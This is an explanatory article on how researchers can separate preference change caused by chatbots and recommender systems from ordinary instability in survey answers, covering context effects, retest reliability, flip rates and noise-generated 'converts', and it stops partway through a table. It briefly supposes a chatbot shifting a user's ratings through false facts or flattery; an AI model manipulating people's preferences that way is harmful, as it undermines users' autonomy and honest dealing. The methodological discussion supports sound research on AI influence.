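# Telling AI-induced preference change apart from ordinary preference instability

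## What it means to say that an AI changed a preference

AI-induced preference change is a change in what a person wants, caused by an AI system. Most research on it concerns chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the videos, songs or products a user sees. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argued that such systems plainly change what people do, that behaviour in turn shapes what people want, and that a system built to satisfy its users' preferences may therefore be changing those preferences. The claim is hard to test because people's stated preferences change a good deal even when nobody is trying to change them. Experimenters have recorded this ordinary instability since at least 1951, and anyone who reports an AI effect has to show a change beyond it.

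Suppose a commuter rates an electric bicycle 6 out of 10, talks about it with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rates it 7. The chatbot may have made her want the bicycle more, or it may only have told her that the battery lasts longer than she had thought. The first rating may have set her thinking about her journey to work, and she would have gone up a point without the chatbot. She may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a higher number. If a week passed between the two ratings, she may have been influenced by a colleague who bought the same model. Or her view may have stayed at about 6.5, and she rounded down the first time and up the second.

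### Preference, attitude, belief, value

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. Researchers infer it from choices, ratings or stated priorities. An attitude is an evaluation of one thing on its own. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) likewise distinguish judging a single alternative from comparing several. Beliefs concern how the world is, whereas preferences and desires concern how a person would like it to be. A value is a general standard, such as thrift or fairness, that someone applies across many choices.

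Strictly, then, the commuter's 7 measures an attitude, and whether her preference changed depends on how she rates the alternatives. If she rates a monthly bus pass 8 on both occasions, the bus still comes first and she will presumably go on buying the pass. If she rates it 6.5 both times, the same one-point change has reversed her ranking. Studies of chatbots mostly collect ratings of this kind, often as agreement with a single statement, so they mostly measure attitudes. Recommender companies rely instead on what users click and watch. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one reported in answer to a question a stated preference. Franklin and colleagues prefer a much wider definition, on which any mental process that produces liking or disliking counts as a preference. On that definition, the change from 6 to 7 would itself be a preference change.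 The narrower definition has the advantage of requiring a comparison between options.

A chatbot can change the commuter's ranking of bicycles without changing her underlying wants. If she always wanted a long range and learns from the chatbot that this bicycle's battery provides one, she may rank it higher because of what she learned. A true fact, a false one and ten minutes of flattery can all lead her to give the same rating of 7, so we can't tell from the rating alone which of them caused the change, let alone whether the influence was manipulative.

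### Preferences that people work out when asked

All of this assumes that the commuter had a definite view of the bicycle before anyone asked, but people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question, the options and the setting bring to mind. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and Preferences*, point out that researchers have used "constructed" to mean both that a preference varies with context and that a person calculates it on the spot. The two usually occur together, because someone who calculates an answer has to use what the context brings to mind, but one can occur without the other.

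In the classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*) showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average gain of $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they considered each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

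Someone with a settled ranking should put a higher price on the bet they picked. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting down too little for the chance of not winning it. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the probabilities. In a later version with real money, one participant said his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

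Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result, with a design that addressed thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that participants behave oddly around psychologists. They still found reversals. Reversals had also appeared on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safer bet in one pair put a higher price on the other bet. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

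Could the students simply have been careless? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a small model. Suppose a proportion p of answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and that people misreport their true preference with probability e₁ when choosing and e₂ when pricing. The expected share of answers that choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher is then

p(1 − e₁)e₂ + (1 − p)e₁(1 − e₂)

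and the expected share that reverse the other way round is

p·e₁(1 − e₂) + (1 − p)(1 − e₁)e₂.

The two kinds of reversal had observed shares of 42.5% and 3.1%. To fit the complete set of answers, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25 for any proportion p. The closest fit is at p = 0.5, where the two expressions are identical and both kinds of reversal should be equally common. The observed shares were far from equal, so response error, meaning random variation around an unchanged preference, cannot produce this pattern alone.

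Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found both random error and systematic shift in the same people. Their 184 participants chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, with other questions in between, and valued each bet four times. Only 16 gave the same value every time for both bets. When the experimenters inferred each bet's value to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various sure sums, 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the classic direction. When participants stated the values directly, 117 reversed in the classic direction and one in the other. Eighty-five people valued the 25% bet at more than £12 yet chose the 80% bet, which could pay at most £12, all eight times.

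Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which of these answers was the real preference, and it is hard to see what in the data could settle it. Averaging over more people shrinks random error toward zero, but it doesn't remove the shift from choosing to pricing, because that shift pushes most people the same way. It is a context effect, meaning a shift caused by the setting or wording of a question, which fades when the setting changes. A study that asked for a choice before a conversation with a chatbot and a price after it could find a large, statistically solid "change" even if the chatbot had no influence. Keeping the wording constant removes that error but leaves a subtler one, since the conversation may change which feature of a bicycle comes to mind first.

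Such shifts can fade quickly, as an experiment on job offers shows. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate job features, such as a short commute or a private office, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, each with two good features and two bad ones, and rated the features again. Their ratings shifted to support whichever job they were choosing. For one pair of jobs, in a sample of 82, a composite score of that support rose from 0.84 to 1.56 at the moment of decision. Ten minutes later it had fallen to 1.01, not significantly different from the starting score. Three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting point within 10 to 15 minutes. The fourth group, students who had chosen the better-paid job with the long commute and the cubicle, did not. In an earlier sample of 28, the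 feature ratings had returned to baseline after a week. The samples were small, the jobs were imaginary, and only the questionnaire at the moment of decision named the employer. Even so, a researcher who measures opinions immediately after a conversation may be measuring a shift when it is largest.

Some preferences are more stable than this. Hoeffler and Ariely proposed that people construct preferences when a domain is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience. To find a domain that was new to everyone, they paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Each student made 45 choices between pairs of noises and then rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the chosen noise below the rejected one. Among students who had heard sample noises beforehand, violations fell from 35% of the earliest choices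 to 21% of the last. The type of practice students had been given made no significant difference to the total number of violations, which fits poorly with Hoeffler and Ariely's view that preferences stabilise mainly through hard trade-offs. Students who had practised on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences afterwards but were no more consistent than the others.

In a further study, 39 students made twelve choices from sets of three microwave ovens. Violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random picks would have produced about two thirds, so preferences were still loose at the end. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because the later choices were made closer in time to the final ratings used as the standard. The general idea is still plausible. If it holds, a stability figure from a familiar subject will understate how much people move on an unfamiliar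 one, and researchers who want to see an AI change minds have a reason to pick subjects on which people have not made up their minds.

### Splitting up an observed change

The explanations for the commuter's extra point fall under four headings:

observed change = AI effect + context effect + drift + response error

The AI effect is the change that would not have happened without the AI. The context effect is change caused by the setting, the wording, or being asked at all. It includes the demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want. Drift is real change that would have happened anyway, such as through the influence of a colleague with a new bicycle. Response error is a mismatch between a person's preference and the answer they give, as when they round six and a half to a whole number.

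For one person the four terms arrive already added together. Researchers get further with groups. They assign people at random either to the AI or to a control condition, ask everyone the same question before and after, and subtract one average change from the other:

effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the control group's change from the AI group's change. If the AI group's average rises from 6.0 to 6.8 while the control group's rises from 6.0 to 6.5, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because other influences, such as colleagues with new bicycles, differ between the groups only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. When people choose their own group, as regular chatbot users and non-users do, a researcher can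 do the same arithmetic but must assume that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

Random assignment makes drift and response error cancel on average. Context effects cancel only to the extent that both groups share the context, which depends on what the control group did during its ten minutes. In every case in the table below, which uses invented figures, the AI group gained 0.8 points after a chatbot argued for the bicycle.

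| What the control group did | Control group's change | Estimated effect | What the estimate still contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.1 | 0.7 | The arguments, plus ten minutes of thinking about bicycles, the experience of a chat and guesses about the study's aim |
| Talked with a chatbot about cooking | +0.2 | 0.6 | Everything specific to bicycles, including guesses about the aim |
| Talked about the bicycle with a chatbot that took no side | +0.5 | 0.3 | The effect of taking a side |
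| Read a fixed text with the same arguments | +0.7 | 0.1 | What conversation adds to the arguments |

The right control depends on the question. The estimate of 0.7 is appropriate for asking what happens when a shop adds a sales chatbot to its website, and the estimate of 0.1 for asking whether AI has a persuasive power that a leaflet lacks. Readers go wrong when they use the first estimate to answer the second question. Demand effects are especially hard to subtract, because a participant who has just spent ten minutes with an enthusiastic chatbot can guess the hypothesis, while one who has sat doing nothing probably cannot.

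An average can also hide movement. If half the AI group moves up a point and the other half moves down a point, the net change is zero because the moves cancel out, even though the gross change, which counts everyone who moved, is 100%.

### How far answers move when nothing has happened

Judging an individual's change requires knowing how much people's answers vary over time without any influence. The usual starting point is retest reliability, the correlation r between two measurements of the same people with the same instrument. It equals 1 when everyone keeps exactly the same relative position, and falls toward 0 as the first answer becomes less useful for predicting the second. Because r depends on relative position, it does not reflect a shift that everyone shares. If every participant's answer rose by exactly one point, r would still be 1.

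The scatter of individual changes follows from r in two steps. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the scores have the same standard deviation (SD) on both occasions, each variance is SD² and the covariance is r × SD², so

variance of change = SD² + SD² − 2r × SD² = 2(1 − r) × SD²

SD of change = SD × √(2(1 − r)).

With r = 0.6 this gives √0.8, or 0.89 of the original SD. With r = 0.9 it gives √0.2, or 0.45. So even on a measure with a retest correlation of 0.6, which sounds respectable, one person's change over time varies nearly as much as scores vary between people.

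Suppose ratings of the bicycle have an SD of 1.5 points. The SD of change is then 1.34 points at a reliability of r = 0.6 and 0.67 points at r = 0.9. If changes follow a normal curve centred on zero, about 46% of people will move by at least a point in either direction at r = 0.6, and about 14% at r = 0.9, even if they never use a chatbot. Clinical psychologists use the same formula to decide whether a patient has really improved. Evans (2019), in *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change*, multiplies the SD of change by 1.96 to find the threshold that only 5% of people would cross through unreliability alone. Here the threshold is 2.6 points at r = 0.6 and 1.3 at r = 0.9, so the commuter's one-point change is below both.

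Evans cautions that a low retest correlation may reflect a noisy instrument or real change in people between the two occasions, and the correlation cannot separate these. In the terms above, it mixes response error with drift. To isolate the instrument's noise, he therefore leans toward using internal consistency for r, which measures how well the items of one questionnaire agree on a single occasion. The mixture is less of a drawback for judging AI effects, because a retest figure from people whom nobody tried to influence, over the same interval, is close to the baseline needed. Clinicians can also subtract the average trend. To identify patients who had responded to treatment, *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* subtracted the control group's average change and calculated the expected scatter from that group's own SD and retest correlation.

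An effect far too small to detect in one person can still be detected in a group. With 500 people in each group and r = 0.6, the standard error of the difference-in-differences, its typical chance variation, is 1.34 × √(2/500), or about 0.085 points. The hypothetical effect of 0.3 points is more than three times that. Subtracting the first rating improves precision only when r is above 0.5, which also follows from the formula for the SD of change. When r is below 0.5, change scores vary more than second ratings, so in a randomised study it would be more precise to compare only the groups' second ratings.

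To compare results across different scales, researchers report a standardised effect, which is the difference between groups divided by the SD of the measure. Here it is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2 SD. Some researchers divide by the SD of change instead, which at r = 0.9 would give 0.45 for the same 0.3-point difference. Two studies can therefore report quite different effects just because they divided by different SDs.

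The last basic trap is regression to the mean. People with extreme first scores tend to score closer to the average the second time, because part of what made the first score extreme was error that does not repeat. When scores have the same mean and SD on both occasions, and the relation between them is linear, the expected second score is the mean plus r times the first score's deviation from it. Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot can win over sceptics, and recruits only people who rated the bicycle 3, where the population average is 6. At r = 0.6, their expected second rating is 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, a gain of 1.2 points even if the chatbot has no effect. A control group recruited by the same rule would also gain 1.2 points on average, so subtracting its gain would correct for the regression. Without that group, the company could credit the chatbot with the whole gain, which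 is four times the 0.3-point effect in the earlier example.

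## How often people change their answers when nothing has happened

The simplest measure of ordinary instability on a question with two possible answers is the flip rate, the share of people who answer differently when asked the identical question again. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, estimated it in 53 of the 59 surveys they ran, and it averaged 23.0%. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, it would have been 50%, so people were nearly halfway between perfect consistency and chance. They were answering questions about candidates and policies, usually only minutes apart, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

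### Asking twice without anyone noticing

Jenke and King score each person 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, and the flip rate is the average score. This rate reflects instability alone only if (1) no material change, such as news that alters what the question means, occurs between the two occasions, (2) people don't remember the question or their first answer, and (3) the people who drop out before the second asking are as stable as those who stay.

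Waiting longer between the two surveys helps people forget their first answers, but it also gives events more time to change their preferences, and more participants drop out. If people with steadier preferences are more likely to return, the measured share who change their answers will be too low.

Jenke and King get round this by asking the same question twice within one survey, using a type that is hard to remember, called a conjoint question. Each person sees a table describing two imaginary candidates with random attributes, such as party, age, race and education, and picks one. After a few more pairs, included as distractors, the first pair comes back, usually with the candidates in the opposite order. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, had used the same method with 9,472 people, and none reported noticing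 a repeat. People may notice and say nothing, but Jenke and King (2026), in their *Supplementary Appendix*, found that even people who claimed to remember the earlier pair were no better at recalling which candidate they had picked.

For a historical comparison, Jenke and King used a 1948 survey in Elmira, New York, in which interviewers recorded the same people's vote choice twice, a month apart. Because they made no assumptions about dropouts, they could only place the flip rate between 11% and 33%. The midpoint, 22%, is very close to the modern average, but the range is wide, and some voters may have really changed their minds in that month.

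How often people change their answers depends on the question, so the 23% figure does not apply everywhere. When Jenke and King repeated standard survey questions, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. That 53% includes moves of any size, and people answering at random would differ about 86% of the time. Clayton and colleagues asked people to choose between candidates and answer ordinary questions, then repeated both after about a week. People changed 20.5% of their candidate choices, compared with 2.6% to 13.3% of their answers to three ordinary questions on party preference, affirmative action and the size of government. Some of that gap may be due to memory, since an answer about one's party is easier to recall than a choice between two invented politicians. Still, most studies of chatbots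 use ordinary statements, so a critic who cited 23% against all of them would often overstate the noise.

The flip rate also depends on who is answering and how. It was around 50% among people who spent about two seconds on a candidate pair, fell as people took longer, and levelled off at 22% after roughly ten seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey flipped 13 percentage points more often than those who were not preoccupied at all, and the oldest group flipped 11 points less often than the youngest. A baseline from attentive retirees will therefore be too low for distracted students. A baseline from simulated people will be lower still. Jenke and King had Anthropic's model Claude generate 1,500 artificial respondents to match their human ones, and the artificial respondents were far more consistent.

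### What failed to lower the flip rate

Fixing badly written questions did not measurably reduce how often people changed their answers in four experiments by Jenke and King. The experiments compared older questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, with versions rewritten to fix known faults such as missing labels and two questions rolled into one. Answers were slightly more stable for two of the rewrites and slightly less stable for the other two, but none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. A wording that pushes people toward one answer pushes them that way both times they are asked, so removing the push can correct the average without making anyone more consistent.

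Another possible cause is priming, in which an earlier question brings certain thoughts to mind. If people change their answers because they have different thoughts in mind each time, putting the same prime before both askings should make them change less often. Jenke and King tried five primes and saw almost no difference in how often people changed. The primes did affect which answers people gave. One about age moved the first choice by 11.3 percentage points but had almost no effect on the second. Another, about gender, had no detectable effect on the first choice but moved the second by 10.8 points. Repeating a prime therefore did not reproduce the same state of mind, so the experiment is a weaker test of this explanation than the nearly unchanged rate suggests.

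People may change their answers partly because they hardly care which candidate wins. They changed their choice more often when the two candidates were more alike. But in a survey of 506 people, about 20% still changed their choice when the candidates differed on all six attributes. Jenke and King conclude that near-indifference explains only a small part of the instability. That is a reasonable reading, but candidates who differ on every attribute can still be about equally appealing overall. A voter may like one for her party and the other for his experience, and find the choice as hard as one between similar candidates.

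### Why answers change

Researchers have argued for sixty years about why people change their answers when nothing has happened, and the reason affects what someone can conclude when a person answers differently after talking with an AI.

The most pessimistic account is Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. If opinions had been changing gradually, people's second answers should have predicted their third better than their first answers did, because less time had passed. Instead, both predicted it equally well. Converse showed that this would happen if some people never changed their answers and the rest answered at random.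 On a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, this model fitted almost perfectly, with less than 20% of the electorate in the group that never changed. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

Converse called the random answers meaningless, and later writers call them non-attitudes. If he is right, many participants in a study of AI persuasion on an obscure policy have no preference for the AI to change. A chatbot might give them one, which would be a real effect but different from changing a settled view. A researcher could check for this by looking separately at people who already cared about the subject. Converse did so when he considered whether badly written questions explained the random answers. People who had raised an issue unprompted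 elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same question.

His critics, among them Christopher Achen in 1975, replied that most people do have stable attitudes, and that vague questions record them with error. On this view, fluctuations in someone's answers after an AI conversation are weak evidence about the person, and averaging several good questions should reveal the underlying attitude. If that average changes more than it does in a control group, then on the same view the attitude has changed. Jenke and King's failed rewrites are evidence against the claim that vague wording causes the error, but not against the claim that most people have stable attitudes.

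Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both positions. They complained that "error" had become a name for unexplained variance. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging whichever ones come to mind at that moment. This depends partly on chance, but considerations the person has thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. In May, one teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

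Suppose 80% of someone's considerations favour a policy, and only one comes to mind each time they are asked about it. Over the long run they will support the policy 80% of the time, but two successive answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Zaller and Feldman tested this idea by interviewing people twice, a month apart, and asking what had been on their minds as they answered. When all of someone's remarks pointed the same way, 87% to 96% gave the same answer in both interviews, depending on the issue. When the remarks split evenly, 50% to 59% did, although those groups had only 7 to 11 people each. Conflict among the remarks in a single interview predicted almost nothing about whether answers would change. People tended to see one side at a time and to be unaware that they also had considerations on the other.

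This account poses the biggest problem for a claim of AI influence, because it allows answers to change a lot while the underlying mixture stays the same. Even one earlier survey question can have this effect. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so when first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Asking again later in a different setting might expose this context effect.

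Jenke and King add a fourth explanation, which they call intrinsic human stochasticity: some randomness belongs to the person and would remain under a perfect questionnaire. To isolate it, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and that nothing else was known. People then voted for four offices. Anyone trying to be right as often as possible should choose A every time, but 45% did not vote consistently. Across eight versions, the average was 50.5%. Jenke and King see this as evidence of probability matching, a habit in which someone who is 75% sure of an option picks it about 75% of the time. If p is the probability of picking a given option, and each choice is independent, then

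expected flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If someone independently chooses an option with probability p = 0.75 each time, two of their answers will differ 37.5% of the time, even though their beliefs never change. But splitting votes across four offices could be deliberate hedging rather than randomness. In another version, people divided ten votes between two candidates, and a split there looks even more deliberate. The experiments are good evidence that many people don't always pick the likelier option, but they are less convincing as an explanation of why someone answers the same question differently ten minutes later. Jenke and King say their claim doesn't depend on which model of random choice is correct, and they count Zaller and Feldman's shifting considerations as one possible source of the randomness.

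If some of the randomness in people's answers is intrinsic, no questionnaire will bring the flip rate to zero, so one person's switch is very weak evidence of AI influence. The four accounts hardly disagree about the average effect in a randomised experiment. If the AI did nothing, both groups should flip equally often in each direction. The accounts disagree about whether a difference between the groups means that people formed an opinion where they had none, changed their attitude, or thought more readily of a consideration they already had.

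### Risk and ambiguity

Many preferences are measured as scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and for these the baseline is retest reliability. The largest collection of such evidence concerns risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, taken repeatedly from 579,114 respondents. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, and others ask how often they do risky things, such as drink or gamble. In behavioural tasks, people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst. The statistical model separated random error from real change over the years, so its reliability figure describes how consistent a measure would be before people had time to change.

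| Type of measure | Average reliability | Range across areas of life |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

At a reliability of 0.25, changes in individual scores on a behavioural task have an SD 1.22 times that of the scores themselves, so a behavioural result is not necessarily stronger proof of influence than a self-report, though researchers often treat it that way. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons why behavioural tasks are less reliable than self-reports. A laboratory task can be so structured that it hides differences between people, it may partly test arithmetic, and it would take many rounds to estimate a lasting trait. People describing their own habits can draw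 on years of memories.

The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or lower between measures of different types. An AI that made people choose riskier lotteries would therefore not necessarily have made them more willing to take other kinds of risks.

Preferences about ambiguity are even less stable. A bet is ambiguous when the odds are known only roughly, as when forecasters put the chance of winning between 30% and 70%. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, cite an earlier experiment in which 85% of people kept the same preference about risk over two months, but only 57% kept the same preference about ambiguity. In one of their own experiments, 268 people did the same tasks twice, nine days apart. When people named the sure sum they would accept in place of an uncertain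 bet, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.50 to 0.56. When they named a known probability of winning that was as attractive as the uncertain bet, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.24. For a single choice between two kinds of uncertainty, it was 0.26.

Although individual answers changed this much, most group averages stayed about the same. The average sure sum for an ambiguous bet went from $28.72 to $29.06. But for bets on which two forecasters gave conflicting odds, the average rose from $27.27 to $29.94, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002), even though nobody had tried to influence the group.

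In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues averaged seven versions of each task. The correlations rose to between 0.61 and 0.75 for sure sums and to between 0.50 and 0.61 for matching probabilities, but only to about 0.32 for direct choices, which allowed just two answers.

### How noise produces converts

Anyone who counts "converts" in a study of AI persuasion needs to know how many would appear if the AI did nothing. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a policy twice. Of these, 600 truly favour it and 400 truly oppose it, and nobody's view changes. Each answer has the same chance τ of being wrong, independently of the other, which again gives a flip rate of 2τ(1 − τ). Clayton and colleagues turn this round to recover the error from an observed flip rate F:

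τ = (1 − √(1 − 2F)) / 2.

A flip rate of 23% gives τ = 0.13, so about 13% of answers misstate the person's preference. Applying that error rate to the 1,000 people gives the following results, rounded to whole people.

| True view | Said "oppose" first | Of these, then said "favour" | Said "favour" first | Of these, then said "oppose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour (600) | 78 | 68 | 522 | 68 |
| Oppose (400) | 348 | 45 | 52 | 45 |
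| All (1,000) | 426 | 113 | 574 | 113 |

If a chatbot conversation took place between the two answers, 113 of the 426 recorded opponents (27%) would appear to have been persuaded to support the policy. None of them changed their minds, since 68 supported it all along and misreported their view the first time, and 45 opposed it all along and misreported their view the second time. Another 113 people's answers changed from support to opposition. The gross change is 226 people, about 23%, and the net change is zero, with 574 recorded supporters both times.

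If a study recruits only opponents, it has no supporters whose apparent switches would offset the opponents' apparent conversions. This is regression to the mean for a yes-or-no answer. The 27% figure also depends heavily on the question. On an ordinary survey question with a flip rate of 5%, the error rate is about 2.6%, and only 6% of recorded opponents would appear to convert.

Now suppose the chatbot truly persuades 40 of the 400 true opponents, or one in ten. The share of recorded opponents who switch rises from 27% to 33%. If a study reported only the 33%, the chatbot would look more than three times as persuasive as it was. The same random errors make the net change look too small. Recorded support rises by only 30 people, because random errors in yes-or-no answers pull every percentage toward 50% and multiply differences by 1 − 2τ, here 0.74. Clayton and colleagues correct for this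 by dividing by that factor, and 30 divided by 0.74 recovers the 40, allowing for rounding.

Two answers from each person aren't enough to identify the real converts, but a third would help. If all 113 apparent converts in the table had really changed their minds, 87% of them should say "favour" when asked again. If none had, 57% should, the same share as in the whole group.

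## Repeated moral judgments: random error or a changed mind

Researchers can ask someone the same question many times to see whether the answers scatter around one view or gradually move away from it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected up to ten answers per person to the same moral questions to learn how well AI models trained on people's judgments continue to predict them. Nobody tried to influence the participants, so the study gives a baseline for multi-day research on AI influence.

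### The kidney task

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including child dependents, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes, drinking before diagnosis and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took about 8.4 days. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Another 823 passed the attention checks but stopped earlier, which may make the figures too low.

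The simpler of the study's two measures is response instability. For each repeated case, Keswani and colleagues found the patient a person chose more often and calculated the share of the person's answers that were for the other patient. That share averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the case, and was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

These percentages measure how often a person gives their less common answer, so they can't be compared with the 23% average flip rate for candidate choices. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten askings has an instability of 20%, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers disagree, which is a flip rate of 36%. Even random answers would average well below 50% on this measure. A person who tossed a coin every time would usually pick one patient more often by luck, and would average 38% over ten askings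 or 34% over six.

Answers were less stable when a person's own priorities made the two patients nearly equal, when the person seemed to weigh more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because random error would also reverse choices most often when the options are nearly tied. But the link is evidence against carelessness as the main cause. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier study with ten sessions over two weeks, adds to that evidence. In one hard case, its participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it.

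### Fitting a rule to each session

The second measure, model instability, draws on all 60 answers in a session. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session, which predicts the choice from a weighted sum of the patients' features. They then ran the models from two sessions on the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

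If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If someone starts to care less about drinking and more about waiting time, the fitted weights can show this change even if the person answers all six repeated cases as before.

### What the timing of disagreement can reveal

Suppose each answer misstates the person's preference with probability τ, and the preference itself switches with probability d between one session and the next. Answers given k sessions apart then differ with probability

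F(k) = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2τ)² × (1 − 2d)ᵏ].

With no drift, d is zero and F(k) is 2τ(1 − τ) at every distance, the same flip rate as before. Drift makes F(k) rise as the sessions get further apart. A mood that lasts for one session makes answers from different days disagree more often than answers from the same day, but the rate is the same whether those days are close together or far apart. The table uses invented figures in which τ is 10%, d is 3%, and the mood has a 5% chance of reversing the preference in any session.

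| What varies | Same session | One session apart | Two apart | Four apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response error only | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Error and passing moods | 18% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Error and drift | 18% | 20% | 22% | 25% |

The same-session column shows how much repeated answers disagree before anyone has had time to change. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, base their method on this disagreement. They count a reversal within one short session as error, and allow that a reversal between sessions may be a true change. Keswani and colleagues asked about each of the six cases twice per session, so they could have compared reversals within and between sessions, but they did not report this. Their data are public, so others could make the comparison.

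They compared model stability with the time between sessions and found a rank correlation of −0.12. Agreement fell slightly as the gap grew, suggesting some drift, but the gap explains very little of the variation. The correlation also pools sessions from different people, and the longest gaps come mostly from those who completed four or five sessions, who may differ from the rest. Comparing sessions within each person would avoid mixing in those differences.

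Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, analyzed data from 18 people who had made the same ten choices between gambles 20 times. He counted the reversals between every pair of repetitions, checked whether the count rose as the repetitions got further apart, and shuffled each person's answers 100,000 times to see what chance would produce. The correlation between reversals and distance was positive for 15 of the 18 people and statistically significant for six. Critics replied that the test's false-alarm rate was unknown and that the result did not hold in the other two-thirds of the same people's choices. It is still unclear whether ordinary preferences drift measurably within one experiment.

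### Could too few answers explain it?

A model fitted to 60 answers will partly fit chance features of those answers, which is called overfitting. Two such models of the same person will therefore differ even if the person's preferences never changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured the size of this effect by simulating a participant who always applied the same ranked list of rules, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and considering dependents only to break a tie. They gave this simulated participant the comparisons that real participants had seen and fitted a model to each session.

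| Agreement between logistic models | First study (19 people) | Second study (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulated chooser, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Same real person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |

A perfectly consistent person would therefore have shown more than 60% of the disagreement found between a real person's sessions. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining five to seven points as evidence that people change their decision rule from session to session. That goes too far, because the simulated chooser never made a mistake, and a person with a fixed rule who slipped occasionally would also fall below 90%. A fairer baseline would add slips to the simulation at the rate seen in the repeated cases.

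But overfitting lowers agreement between neighbouring sessions as much as between distant ones, so it cannot explain the small decline over time that Keswani and colleagues found.

### People whose rules became simpler

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on each measure, which gave four types.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
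|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | A simple rule became simpler |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | A more complex rule became simpler |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | A complex rule stayed much the same |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The most complex rules, with large shifts in the weights |

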